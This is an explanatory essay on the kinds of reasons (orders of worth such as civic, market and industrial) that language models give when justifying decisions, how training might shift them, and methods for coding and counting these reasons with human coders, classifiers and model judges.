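# Which kinds of reasons language models give when they justify decisions

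## Kinds of reasons and how a model learns to give them

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them which applicant to interview, how to split an inheritance or which public service to cut. The answers usually come with different kinds of reasons, such as efficiency, equal treatment or what the community has always done. Researchers who study these differences want to know whether a model tends to give some kinds of reasons over others, and whether its training caused that tendency.

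Here, *register* means a kind of reason that appeals to one idea of what is good or fair, such as efficiency or tradition. People in public disputes draw on a wide range of registers, but most studies of language models have used narrower lists, taken from moral philosophy or the psychology of values. Their findings therefore depend heavily on what each list includes.

### A decision, its cause and its justification

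Suppose a town council must close one of its two library branches, Hill Street or Riverside, and votes to close Riverside. The vote is the decision. Its cause is whatever produced it, which might be a consultant's spreadsheet, an old quarrel between two councillors, or the fact that Hill Street came first on the agenda. The justification is what the council tells residents to show that the closure is acceptable. *Remarks on the Nature of Justification* (Susen, 2017) defines justifying as giving reasons for the validity, legitimacy and defensibility of an action, a belief or a social arrangement. That definition doesn't require the reasons to have motivated anyone. A councillor who voted out of spite can still give a good justification, and a councillor who explains her vote honestly can be wrong about why she voted as she did.

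For a language model, the decision is the words "close Riverside". The cause is a calculation over billions of numbers, and its result may have depended on something as trivial as which branch the user typed first. The justification is the paragraph of reasons that the user reads. Researchers call an explanation that the model gives after stating its choice a post-hoc explanation, and they use *faithfulness* for the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. Whether models are faithful is a hard question with its own experiments. Counting registers does not depend on the answer, because residents will read the stated reasons, argue with them and perhaps repeat them whether or not they are faithful.

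A response's stance (the position it takes) is also separate from its reasons. Efficiency favours Hill Street if the council counts loans per hour of staff time, but it may favour Riverside if the council counts heating cost per visitor. So a researcher who records only which branch a model would close learns nothing about its reasons, and those reasons can change after training while the model's decisions stay the same.

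### The orders of worth

The French sociologist Luc Boltanski and economist Laurent Thévenot developed the scheme that comes closest to the range of reasons people give in everyday public life. It began with a game in the early 1980s, in which they asked nurses, salespeople and other professionals to sort strangers into groups using details of the strangers' work and social background. Cloutier, Gond and Leca (2017), in *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations*, recount that players from very different backgrounds managed to agree on a classification and defended it with principles of justice as well as logic.

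From there the two built a general theory of disputes. Boltanski and Thévenot (1999), in *The Sociology of Critical Capacity*, start from the moment when somebody says aloud that something is wrong. Both the critic and the person criticized must then give reasons, and some reasons, such as "I don't agree with you because I don't like your face", do not count. Their example is a collision between two drivers. One has a sick wife and a humiliating boss, and the other has just lost his mother and had a book rejected. To settle the matter without violence, they have to set these troubles aside as private and talk about the highway code and the state of the tyres. On this account, a justification is legitimate if the speaker could stand by it in front of anyone.

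Each *order of worth* is a principle for ranking people and things by what they contribute to some common good. Boltanski and Thévenot derived the orders from three kinds of material. They took the arguments from fieldwork on real disputes. They took the principles from classic works of political philosophy, which state them in full, as people in a quarrel rarely do. They took the people and objects that belong to each order from advice books for people working in companies, including a public relations manual and two trade-union handbooks. *On Justification* (Boltanski and Thévenot, 2006), the English translation of their main book, matches each of the six orders with one philosopher.

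| Register | Common good it appeals to | Who ranks high | What settles worth | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Efficiency, productivity | Experts and professionals | A trial or a measurement: does it work? | Saint-Simon |
| Civic | The collective interest, equality, solidarity | Delegates and representatives of a group | A vote, or the text of a law | Rousseau |
| Domestic | Tradition, trust, loyalty within a chain of personal ties | Elders, parents, bosses | The judgement of someone trusted; an exemplary story | Bossuet |
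| Fame | Recognition by other people | Celebrities, opinion leaders | How many people know and esteem it | Hobbes |
| Market | Competition for scarce goods that others want | Successful buyers and sellers | A deal and its price | Adam Smith |
| Inspired | Grace, creativity, originality | Artists, saints, eccentrics | An inner certainty that needs no outside approval | Augustine |

Two pairs in the table are easy to mix up. Market and industrial reasons both sound economic, but a product can be efficient to make and impossible to sell. Boltanski and Thévenot insist that economic life rests on both principles, each with its own test. Domestic and fame reasons can both appeal to "reputation", which in the domestic register means standing among people who know you, based on your place in a network of personal ties, while in the fame register (also translated as "renown" or "opinion") it means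 the number of people who admire you, most of them strangers.

Here are five ways to justify the same closure, one register to a sentence:

- Industrial: Riverside should close because Hill Street lends twice as many books for every hour its staff work.
- Civic: Riverside should close because all residents have an equal claim to a library, and those near Hill Street have no other within reach.
- Domestic: Riverside should close because Hill Street has served the same families for four generations, and the town should stand by it.
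- Fame: Riverside should close because Hill Street is the branch that people across the county know and admire.
- Market: Riverside should close because buyers will pay far more for its site than for Hill Street's.

An inspired version is harder to write for a council meeting. A councillor might say that something in the Hill Street reading room makes people want to write poetry, but she would have no evidence to offer a colleague who did not feel it.

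A sentence's register depends on how its reason justifies the decision, and vocabulary is only a clue to that. "Riverside's site would fetch two million pounds, but we owe Riverside's readers a library" mentions a price, but the justification is the obligation to readers. *Conceptual Mapping of Controversies* (Draude, Dürrschnabel and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in its coding of 26 German news articles about electric cars. Trained sociologists marked whether each article used a register as a justification or merely as a topic, and whether any criticism of the register came from inside or outside it. In one of the two journals, the environmental register appeared in 12 of 14 articles but served as a justification in only 7. The articles were hand-picked, so these figures can't be generalized to the German press, but they suggest that we should expect an error of about this size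 when words are counted as reasons.

People also use one register to attack another. The mildest criticism stays within the register, as when a resident accepts that loans per staff hour should decide the matter but points out that the consultant left out e-books. A sharper criticism exposes something that doesn't belong in the test. Boltanski and Thévenot give the example of a school exam, supposedly a measure of ability, in which the examiner responds to a pupil's accent and elegant jacket. The remedy is an exam without such influences. The most radical critic rejects the test itself. In their other school example, an exam goes on while police beat student protesters outside, and a teacher says that what matters now is solidarity with the students. A resident does the same at the library meeting if she says that loans per staff hour are beside the point and that the council should ask who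 will have no library at all.

Disputes can also end in a compromise, in which people use two registers without saying which principle ranks them. Workers' rights are a common example, since they combine the civic idea of a citizen with rights and the industrial idea of a productive worker. *Traduttore, traditore?* (Grattarola, Gond and Haefliger, 2023) describes a factory that will promote managers on both seniority and technical skill but sets no rule for weighing them. The vagueness helps avoid conflict, but it also makes the compromise easy to attack, because anybody can ask for the rule. Chatbot answers that "balance efficiency with fairness" without saying how have the same form, so any single label a coder gives them will be wrong.

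One part of Boltanski and Thévenot's theory is hard to apply to language models. In their account, a dispute involves things as well as words, such as loan records, a ballot box or a buyer's offer, and people back their reasons by submitting to a test that could go against them. Thévenot's *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory* separates this "reality test", which is open to challenge, from the ceremonial "peak moment", in which everything in the setting fits so well that there is no opening for criticism. A researcher who asks a model one question and records the answer has set up neither. The answer contains a register's vocabulary and typical arguments, which is enough to count registers. But because nobody has challenged the answer, it is little evidence of whether the model could defend a register.

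### New registers and old objections

Boltanski and Thévenot left their list open, writing that the number six was not "a magical one" and wondering whether a green or a communicative kind of worth was already forming. The best-documented addition is the *project* register, in which people earn respect by being adaptable, well connected and always starting something new with others. Boltanski and Chiapello (2002), in *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, found it when they compared about 500 pages of French management writing from the 1960s with a similar amount from the 1990s. Project words rose from 1,114 occurrences to 3,996, while industrial words fell from 6,764 to 4,972. They caution that these counts need careful reading, because the older texts mostly praised industrial values and the newer ones often mentioned them in order to criticise them.

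The *green* register treats the health of the environment as a good in itself. *An Ecological Justification?* (Lafaye and Thévenot, 2017) sets out three possibilities: environmental reasons might fit into the existing orders, form a new order on the same pattern, or force a revision of the pattern that all the orders share. This is hard to settle because the same statement can express different kinds of reasons. In the library example, "Riverside should close because its boiler burns twice as much gas" is an industrial reason if the speaker cares about waste, a market reason if she cares about the bill, and a green reason only if she would still say it if gas were free.

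Critics can fairly ask what a list of registers explains if anyone can add to it. Cloutier and colleagues report a study that proposes eight emerging justifications for energy policy alone. But under the theory, a candidate must treat all people as equal in their humanity and may rank them only provisionally, by a worth that others can also acquire. A eugenic order fails because it fixes people's rank permanently. Grattarola and colleagues list further conditions, including that high standing must require some effort and that unequal standing must benefit society. These conditions are a decent reply on behalf of the theory, but they don't make counts comparable across studies. If the project register gets its own category, the industrial share of the same text drops, so percentages from a six-register study can't be compared with those from an eight-register study.

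The scheme draws only on philosophers from the Western canon, and its fieldwork and nearly all its advice books are French. Boltanski and Thévenot qualify their description of the civic order with "at least in its French version", and remark that one move, exposing hidden personal ties in the name of the public interest, is extremely common in France. Boltanski and Chiapello disclaim any universal validity for models built on the French case. There is some evidence that the orders apply elsewhere, but it is limited. Lamont and Thévenot (2010), in *Forms of valuing nature*, compared modes of justification in French and American environmental disputes, and Grattarola and colleagues report that researchers have found the six orders at work in other Western societies in the late twentieth century. Boltanski said more generally, in an interview with La Vie des idées, that a model starts from a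 local point of view and that applying it to everything is a main cause of dogmatism. The American comparison is reassuring for language models, which learn mostly from English text, but it is not evidence that the scheme fits answers written in Hindi or Yoruba.

The categories also overlap, and some settings need finer ones. In *For What It's Worth* (2020), the sociologist David Stark explains that he took up the idea of orders of worth but did not adopt the six orders themselves. He and a colleague studied the trading room of a Wall Street bank, where each desk, including merger arbitrage and index, had its own principle for judging what something was worth. The original scheme would presumably classify all of these principles as "market". Real situations mix registers, and the theory has a name for the mixture, but coders still have to agree on where one register stops. Draude and colleagues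 needed group discussion among specialists to resolve their ambiguous cases.

A last objection concerns power. The theory treats no order as superior in principle, but in practice some reasons win more often. Cloutier and colleagues describe a study of four British public hearings on fracking in which market justifications took precedence. Susen also stresses that people come to these arguments with unequal resources. I don't count this against the scheme as a way of sorting reasons, since an observer needs neutral categories to notice that one of them dominates. But it matters for language models, because some kinds of reasons already dominate the public arguments they learn from.

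### Four other schemes, tried on the library

Studies of language models seldom use the orders of worth. They mostly use four older schemes, each built for a different purpose.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed *moral foundations* theory to explain why moral judgement differs across cultures and political camps. It sorts moral concerns into care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (purity and the avoidance of degradation). Some versions add liberty, and a recent one splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned.

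Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, developed his *basic values* from surveys in many countries. For him, a value is a broad goal that guides a person's life. The usual list has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (towards people close to you) and universalism (towards everyone, and nature too). He arranged them in a circle so that values that tend to conflict, such as power and universalism, are opposite each other.

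Philosophers divide reasons differently. A *consequentialist* reason justifies an act by its results. A *deontological* reason appeals to a duty, right or rule that holds at least partly regardless of results, such as the duty to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

Lawrence Kohlberg described moral reasoning as developing through *six stages*. At stage 1 people reason from punishment and obedience, and at stage 2 from self-interest and fair exchange. At stage 3 they reason from the wish to have others' approval and be a good person, and at stage 4 from law and social order. At stage 5 they reason from a social contract and individual rights, and at stage 6 from universal ethical principles. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and ignored which option they chose.

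A careful coder might label the five library sentences like this. The example also shows that coders can reasonably disagree, since another could defend different labels in several cells.

| Register of the sentence | Moral foundation | Schwartz value | Consequentialist or deontological | Kohlberg stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial (loans per staff hour) | None | Achievement, loosely | Consequentialist | No clear stage |
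| Civic (equal claim to a library) | Fairness | Universalism | Deontological | 5, or 4 if the claim rests on law |
| Domestic (four generations of families) | Loyalty | Tradition | Deontological | 3 |
| Fame (known across the county) | None | Power, as prestige | Consequentialist, if losing it would hurt the town | 3 |
| Market (price of the site) | None | Power, as wealth | Consequentialist | 2, doubtfully |

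Three of the five sentences have no label under moral foundations, because efficiency, fame and price are not moral concerns in Haidt's sense. Even proportionality does not fit the industrial sentence, which is about how much Hill Street produces rather than what its staff deserve. If a study finds that a model appeals mainly to care and fairness, then, the finding covers only the model's moral reasons, and the model could still talk about efficiency very often.

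Schwartz's values cover more ground but put the fame and market sentences in the same category. They are also awkward to apply to institutions because they describe what a person wants out of life. *Achievement*, for example, means personal success by the standards of one's society, so it doesn't fit a branch library. A coder has to translate a claim about an institution into a claim about somebody's motives, and different coders will do this differently.

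Philosophy's split between consequentialist and deontological reasons loses the most detail. It labels appeals to efficiency, fame and market value consequentialist, and appeals to equality and tradition deontological. A model could switch entirely from civic reasons ("everyone has an equal claim") to domestic ones ("we stand by our own") without changing its deontological score. The label also depends on wording. Rewording the civic reason as "closing Hill Street would leave the most people without a library" would change its label to consequentialist, although its concern for equal access would hardly change.

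Kohlberg's stages raise a different problem because they rank reasons. The civic sentence would rank near the top and the market sentence near the bottom. Boltanski and Thévenot reject such a ranking and consider price as legitimate a test in a market as a vote is in civic life. When a study reports that a model reasons at a high stage, the result may partly reflect the model's register, a preference for talking about rights and principles rather than exchange or family.

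Other reasons fit moral foundations better than the orders of worth. An example is a sixth sentence, "Riverside should close because a blind man who spends every afternoon at Hill Street would have nowhere to go." Moral foundations has an obvious label for it, care, but the orders of worth have no exact match. Cloutier and colleagues include caring in their short definition of the domestic register, but Boltanski and Thévenot place love outside justification, as a way of dealing with people in which nobody keeps track of who owes what. Thévenot later added another kind of attachment that is hard to defend in public, the ease a person feels in surroundings long shaped by her own use. Someone who has sat in the same corner of Riverside for ten years would suffer a real loss if it closed, but would have no register that suits the complaint well. Since people bring chatbots private troubles as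 well as questions about public budgets, a complete account of chatbots' reasons would need both the orders of worth and a category for care.

Researchers have trained automatic classifiers for several of these schemes, and a classifier inherits every blank cell in the table.

### Where training could put a lean

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a preference for some registers could enter at any of them.

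In *pretraining*, the model reads an enormous collection of text and learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe the most powerful systems as products of imitation, trained to reproduce human linguistic behaviour at scale. The training text includes council minutes, sermons, sales brochures and union leaflets, so a pretrained model can continue a text in any of their registers. When the question doesn't suggest a register, how often the model uses each one will depend partly on the mix of texts in its training. That mix can change considerably over time. A model trained only on the 1990s sample of the French management texts would have seen more than three times as much project vocabulary as one trained only on the 1960s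 sample.

*Supervised fine-tuning* usually comes next. The developer collects example answers, from human writers or from another model, and trains the model to imitate them. This turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. A fairly small set of examples can determine the style of the model's answers. If the people who write them tend to answer questions about public services with a paragraph on fairness and a paragraph on cost, the model will learn to do the same, even though nobody decided that those were the right kinds of reasons to give.

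In *preference training*, a language model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a person or another model compares them and picks the best. Developers often use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

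This stage attracts suspicion because it can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one in the chatbot. In the usual formula, the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose raters see two answers that both close Riverside, one with the civic sentence and one with the market sentence, and pick the civic one 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward model learns a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its score, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from its earlier version. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the civic answer over the market answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a value within the usual range, the factor is about 58, so a chatbot that used to give the two reasons equally often would now give the civic one about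 58 times for every market one.

Real training stops well short of that optimum, and raters hardly ever see two answers that differ only in register. Answers also differ in length, tone and stance, so an answer that seems to score well for its civic reasons may be scoring well for its politeness. The calculation therefore shows that preference training could turn a mild preference into a strong tendency, but whether it does still has to be measured.

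Some developers also train from a *constitution*, a written set of principles. In outline, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and a model judge uses them to choose between answers. This could tilt the model towards certain kinds of reasons more directly, because the principles themselves contain reasons. A document that often mentions harm, honesty and equal respect supplies ready-made language for civic justifications or ones based on care. If it hardly mentions tradition or price, the model has to draw those reasons from its earlier training.

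Developers now also give models a good deal of trial-and-error training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. No checker can mark a decision to close a library as correct, so any effect of this training on justifications would be a side effect. It might lead models to favor reasons based on things that can be measured, though this is a guess.

The reasons that suit a question also depend on its setting. Leibo and colleagues point out that suitable behaviour for a comedy-writing assistant is unsuitable for a customer-service one, and that the same person will accept different things from a chatbot at different times and places. Boltanski and Thévenot similarly held that the register people use depends on the situation. Their example is an aeronautical engineer who, in a single day, tests a prototype, talks sales with the commercial managers, lunches with a senator,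 goes to a union meeting and hears an inspired young pianist. A chatbot that gives civic reasons about a library and market reasons about a used car may be adapting to the situation as any competent adult does. To show that a stage of training pushed the chatbot towards one register, a researcher has to put the same question in the same setting to the model before and after that stage.

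## How kinds of reasons are counted in text

Comparing a model before and after training requires a number for each version, such as the share of its answers that give a civic reason. Social scientists have long used content analysis to produce such numbers from newspapers and speeches. They choose a unit to count, such as a sentence, a claim or a whole article, and write a codebook that defines each category. People label a sample, and the researchers measure how well the labels agree. If there is too much text to read, a program labels the rest, and the researchers check its labels against the human ones. A poor choice at any of these steps can change the final percentage more than a round of training would.

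### Coding disputes by hand

The clearest method for coding the orders of worth is the justifications analysis of the sociologists Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016). Its unit is the claim, which is any act that makes a demand in public, such as a statement to a reporter or a demonstration. For each claim, the coder records who makes it, to whom, by what means, what they demand and why. The coder gives the reasons one or more of seven fixed labels (the original six orders and an ecological one), each marked plus or minus. When protesters in Seattle objected that the World Trade Organization's free-trade policy would increase inequality, the code was "civic +, market −".

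Without the signs, that protest would add one to the market count, although the protesters were attacking the market. A chatbot's statement that "cost should not decide this" would be miscounted in the same way. Such detail can matter a lot, as it did when Draude and colleagues coded articles from two German journals for their study of electric cars. They counted the distinct combinations of codes that groups of articles shared. When they recorded only which of four registers an article touched, the journals looked alike, with 5 combinations in one and 6 in the other. When they added the finer codes for justification, topic and criticism, the counts rose to 19 and 66. Because they kept adding articles until no new combination turned up, their map shows the variety of arguments but can't show how common each one is.

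A codebook also needs rules for borderline cases, and for this subject money is probably the hardest. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio illustrate the market register with the claim that day care costs less in small units than in large ones. Another coder could treat that saving as efficiency and label the claim industrial. Chatbots mention cost so often that this choice could reverse a finding about which of the two registers a model uses more.

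In one of their cases, residents of Viherlaakso, in Finland, defended their district library by pointing out that it cost little to run and that closing it would hardly save the city anything. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio coded this as industrial and market together. They found it startling that people would defend a library without a civic argument, and suspected that the residents were arguing on terms the city had set. A chatbot may also adopt the terms it is given. If the question mentions a budget shortfall, its answer will probably be about budgets, so the wording of the questions affects which kinds of reasons are counted.

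In their sample of Finnish newspaper coverage of globalization from 1999 to 2005, 82% of claims used a civic justification, 55% market, 18% industrial, 10% ecological, 3% fame and 2% domestic. They also compared 267 claims from local disputes in Helsinki and Lyon. Almost half of the justifications from Helsinki's city representatives were industrial, while nearly half of those from Lyon's were civic. The method can therefore detect a difference between two groups of speakers, as a comparison of two models requires. But the Helsinki claims were about school cuts, while the Lyon claims were about parking meters and the children of undocumented immigrants, so some of the difference may come from the topics. Researchers comparing models can avoid this problem by asking each model the same questions.

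Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio give no figure for agreement between coders, so it is hard to know how far their percentages depend on who did the coding. Raw agreement would not have been enough, because coders agree on most sentences by chance when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 sentences and each marks five as civic, but only two of the five are the same. They agree on 94 sentences, since 92 have no mark from either. If each had marked five sentences at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average. The usual measure, *Cohen's kappa*, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a high kappa only shows that the coders apply the same rule, which could be a poor one, such as labelling every mention of money "market".

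### Word lists and labelled arguments

The easiest way to handle more text than people can read is to use a dictionary, a list that links words to categories. Moral foundations dictionaries link words to care, fairness and the other moral foundations. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary to explanations that models gave for their moral choices in several languages. This dictionary gives each word a probability for each foundation, and the researchers averaged the probabilities sentence by sentence. Hindi explanations were shorter and scored lower than English and Chinese ones. A low score can mean that the model gave fewer moral reasons or that it put them in words the dictionary handles badly.

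Counting words from a dictionary ignores how each word is used, so "It would be unfair to close Riverside" and "Nobody could call it unfair to close Riverside" count equally as appeals to fairness. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) therefore used a dictionary only to find candidate passages, and annotators decided from the context whether each one moralised. This is a better use of a word list, although it misses passages that moralise without using any of the listed words.

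Instead of using a list, researchers can train a program on labelled examples. The Touché ValueEval dataset, made for a 2023 competition, has more than 9,000 short arguments. Each consists of a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise, and annotators marked which of 20 value categories, based on Schwartz's, lie behind the argument. A study of reasons needs this separation of stance from premise. But the categories are still personal values, so a program trained on them has the same trouble with institutions as Schwartz's scheme. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) also warns that this kind of training can produce a black box. A classifier may score well because it recognises the reason, or because it detects a word that usually accompanies it.

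### A classifier for eight registers

In *Learning to Classify Morals and Conventions* (2021), Solans, Tauchmann and colleagues made the first attempt to train such a program on the orders of worth. They wanted to know which registers people use when they write about artificial intelligence. They collected 549,590 sentences from GitHub README files (the pages that introduce a software project), abstracts of scientific papers, and Reddit discussions. About a third of the sentences came from texts about AI, and the rest served as a comparison.

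The team trained a separate classifier for each of eight registers, the original six plus project and green. Each one scores a single sentence from 0 to 1, so a sentence can belong to several registers or to none. Labelling took expertise and time, so the team used *active learning*, in which the program helps choose what people label next. Experts first labelled a random set of GitHub sentences. The team trained the classifiers on those labels and ran them on new sentences. The experts then confirmed or corrected a selection of the results, which were added to the next round of training.

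Active learning usually concentrates on sentences that are hard for the program to classify. Here, 60% of the labelled sentences had confident scores, 35% had low scores, and only 5% had scores near the decision threshold, where the hard cases are. If the test sentences came from the same labelled pool, as they seem to have, the test was easier than one on a random sample of real text would be.

| Register | Accuracy | AUC | Training examples | Estimated frequency in the dataset |
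|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 75.0% | 0.708 | 1,289 | 1 in 10 |
| Project | 80.1% | 0.828 | 521 | 1 in 100 |
| Market | 87.0% | 0.931 | 1,082 | 1 in 100 |
| Fame ("renown") | 81.2% | 0.859 | 301 | 1 in 100 |
| Civic | 90.2% | 0.897 | 477 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Inspired | 80.1% | 0.895 | 355 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Domestic | 86.6% | 0.901 | 475 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Green | 90.1% | 0.931 | 280 | 1 in 10,000 |

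The average accuracy is 83.7%. On sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, average accuracy was 79.2% for GitHub, 78.9% for Reddit and 74.8% for the abstracts. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random sentence from the register above a random sentence from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The industrial classifier had the most examples but the lowest accuracy and AUC, presumably because technical vocabulary is common throughout these sources, even in sentences that don't appeal to efficiency. It may also do poorly on chatbot text, which uses a lot of technical vocabulary too.

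Under the codebook, a buzzword is not enough to label a sentence; the sentence must also contain the matching test of worth. For the industrial register, this test is a standardised process that produces something efficiently. Solans and colleagues reject a sentence about "effective" soil mapping that raises farm yields with fewer inputs, because the word "effective" alone is not enough. They accept a sentence that describes dividing up a graph by searching for an optimal boundary.

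Both decisions are debatable. Higher yields from fewer inputs sounds a lot like efficiency, and the sentence about graphs describes an algorithm without justifying anything. The second problem is more serious, because software documentation and abstracts mostly describe things, and a description can contain a register even when nobody is defending a decision. Solans and colleagues acknowledge that registers show up better in discussions where people have to defend their positions. They found that the industrial register makes up about half of the GitHub material, while Reddit is more balanced. This result is therefore mainly about the language used on these sites, and it would be risky to read it as evidence of the reasons people give there.

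### When the register is rare

The last column of the table points to a problem that can't be seen in the accuracy figures. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of civic sentences, and 90% of the sentences it flags are civic in a test where half the sentences are. For every 100 civic and 100 other sentences in the test, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags about 9. If it is then run on 100,000 sentences of real text, the number of correct flags depends on how common civic sentences are, but the number of false alarms hardly does.

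| True frequency | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 8,800 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 8,880 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 8,888 | 0.09% |

Solans and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of sentences are civic. At that frequency, the classifier would label about 9% of the text as civic, and more than 99% of those labels would be wrong.

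This illustration uses round numbers, but they are realistic. Solans and colleagues set each threshold so that at least 90% of flags were right in testing, and their classifiers found between 60% and 92% of the sentences that belonged to each register. They balanced positive and negative examples in training but do not state the balance in the test behind the 90% figure. If that balance was closer to that of real text, the true results would be much better than in this illustration. They also report that the predicted frequencies roughly matched their manual estimates, which would be very unlikely if the civic classifier flagged 9% of all sentences.

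The 1 in 1,000 figure apparently describes the dataset after the team had filtered documents by keyword, so the calculation already includes any increase in the registers' frequency from filtering. The filter was also coarse because it selected whole documents. "License" was among the top keywords for both the market and the civic register, so a software page that mentioned its licence could be included along with all its other sentences. A stricter filter would have to make one sentence in ten civic before even half the flags were right, and it would lose civic sentences that use none of the keywords.

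Researchers can check a classifier directly by having people read a random sample of the sentences it flagged in the text under study. If 150 out of 200 are flagged correctly, then roughly three quarters of all the flags in that text are correct, even if the balanced test gave a different figure. A second sample, drawn from the unflagged sentences, gives an idea of what the classifier missed.

### Correcting a share for known errors

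When the category is common enough, a standard formula can remove the error from an estimated share. It comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. It needs two numbers from a hand-labelled sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly civic answers that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is then

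flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% flags 44% of a model's answers as civic, the corrected share is (0.44 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1), or about 37%. Lower specificity can put the raw count much further off. At a specificity of 70%, a classifier would flag 30% of the answers even if none were civic.

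The correction makes the result less certain, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the true specificity is 70%, the sensitivity is 90% and 30% of answers are flagged, a researcher needs about 200 hand-labelled examples for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They also show how to reduce this number by labelling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many examples of each kind to add.

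However, the formula cannot give a useful estimate for the civic classifier in the illustration. Even if people had labelled 1,000 non-civic sentences to measure its specificity, the 95% interval for a true share of 0.1% would run from zero to about 2.6%. The study's data would be consistent with no civic reasons at all or with about 25 times the real number.

### Language models as coders

Many researchers now give a language model the codebook instead of using a special-purpose classifier. Dunivin (2024) tried this on dense passages with socio-historical codes and found that GPT-4's interpretations were as good as people's, but the older GPT-3.5's were not. Models have improved a lot since, so following a codebook is probably no longer the main obstacle. But a good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) makes this objection to early claims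 that models could replace human annotators, because most of those claims rested on a few isolated tasks.

*NomicLaw* (2025) comes close to what a study of registers would need. Its researchers had language models propose laws and vote on them, then used two models, at least one of which had also taken part in the law-making, to label the dominant legal theme of each justification. They checked these labels against human ones on a random tenth of the data, 220 items. For the justifications of votes, kappa was at least 0.82, which they attributed to the formulaic way models endorse each other's proposals. This is encouraging, since chatbots are often formulaic, but labeling only one dominant theme discards compromises.

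Small labelling errors can seriously distort the later analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with many combinations of models and settings, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 31 to 50% of cases, even with highly capable models of the time. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result could therefore appear to show that a model favours almost any kind of reason. Choosing the prompt in advance removes the temptation to do this, but the labels will still contain errors.

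A model judge may also share the tendencies of the model it labels. If both learned from similar text and similar human preferences, the judge may treat fairness as the normal justification and label a vague sentence about "the community" as a civic reason. Agreement among several judges does not rule this out, because they could all be making the same mistake. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports fairly good agreement (kappa 0.70) between a GPT-5.4 judge and the consensus of a three-model jury, but the only real check for shared mistakes is comparison with human labels.

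Length can distort the count even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a judge wrongly detects a civic reason in 5% of sentences, independently of each other. It will wrongly label about 19% of four-sentence answers and 46% of twelve-sentence answers as civic. If training makes answers longer, the measured civic share will rise even if the model's reasons stay the same. Style can have a similar effect. If a model learns to organise its answers under headings such as "Fairness" and "Cost", its reasons become easier to spot, and the count rises even though the model gave the same reasons before in plain paragraphs. One test is to rewrite a sample of answers in another style and at another length, keeping the reasons the same, and check whether the judge's labels change.

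These distortions are a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. Suppose 40% of answers give a civic reason both before and after training, and the judge's sensitivity stays at 85%, but its specificity falls from 90% to 80% because the new answers are longer. The judge will then flag 40% of the old answers and 46% of the new ones. A researcher who measures the judge's error rates only on the old answers and uses them to correct both figures will get 40% before and 48% after. The correction therefore increases the false effect of training from six percentage points to eight.

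Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's quality can depend on which model's answers it is judging. The judges decided whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a guesser. In biology, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using the judge's error rates on only one model's answers, one biology result confidently favoured the wrong model. In simulations where the judge was weak and its quality differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. A study of training should therefore have people label a sample from each version of the model, preferably without knowing which version wrote what.

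### Turning labels into a comparison

The simplest summary is the share of each register, which depends on whether the researcher divides by claims or by justifications. In the Finnish globalization data, 82% of claims were at least partly civic. The shares of claims add up to 170% because a claim can have several justifications. Dividing by that total gives the shares of justifications, which are 48% for civic and 32% for market. The share of claims measures how often a reader will meet a civic reason, while the share of justifications describes the mix of reasons. Longer answers tend to raise the share of claims but need not change the share of justifications.

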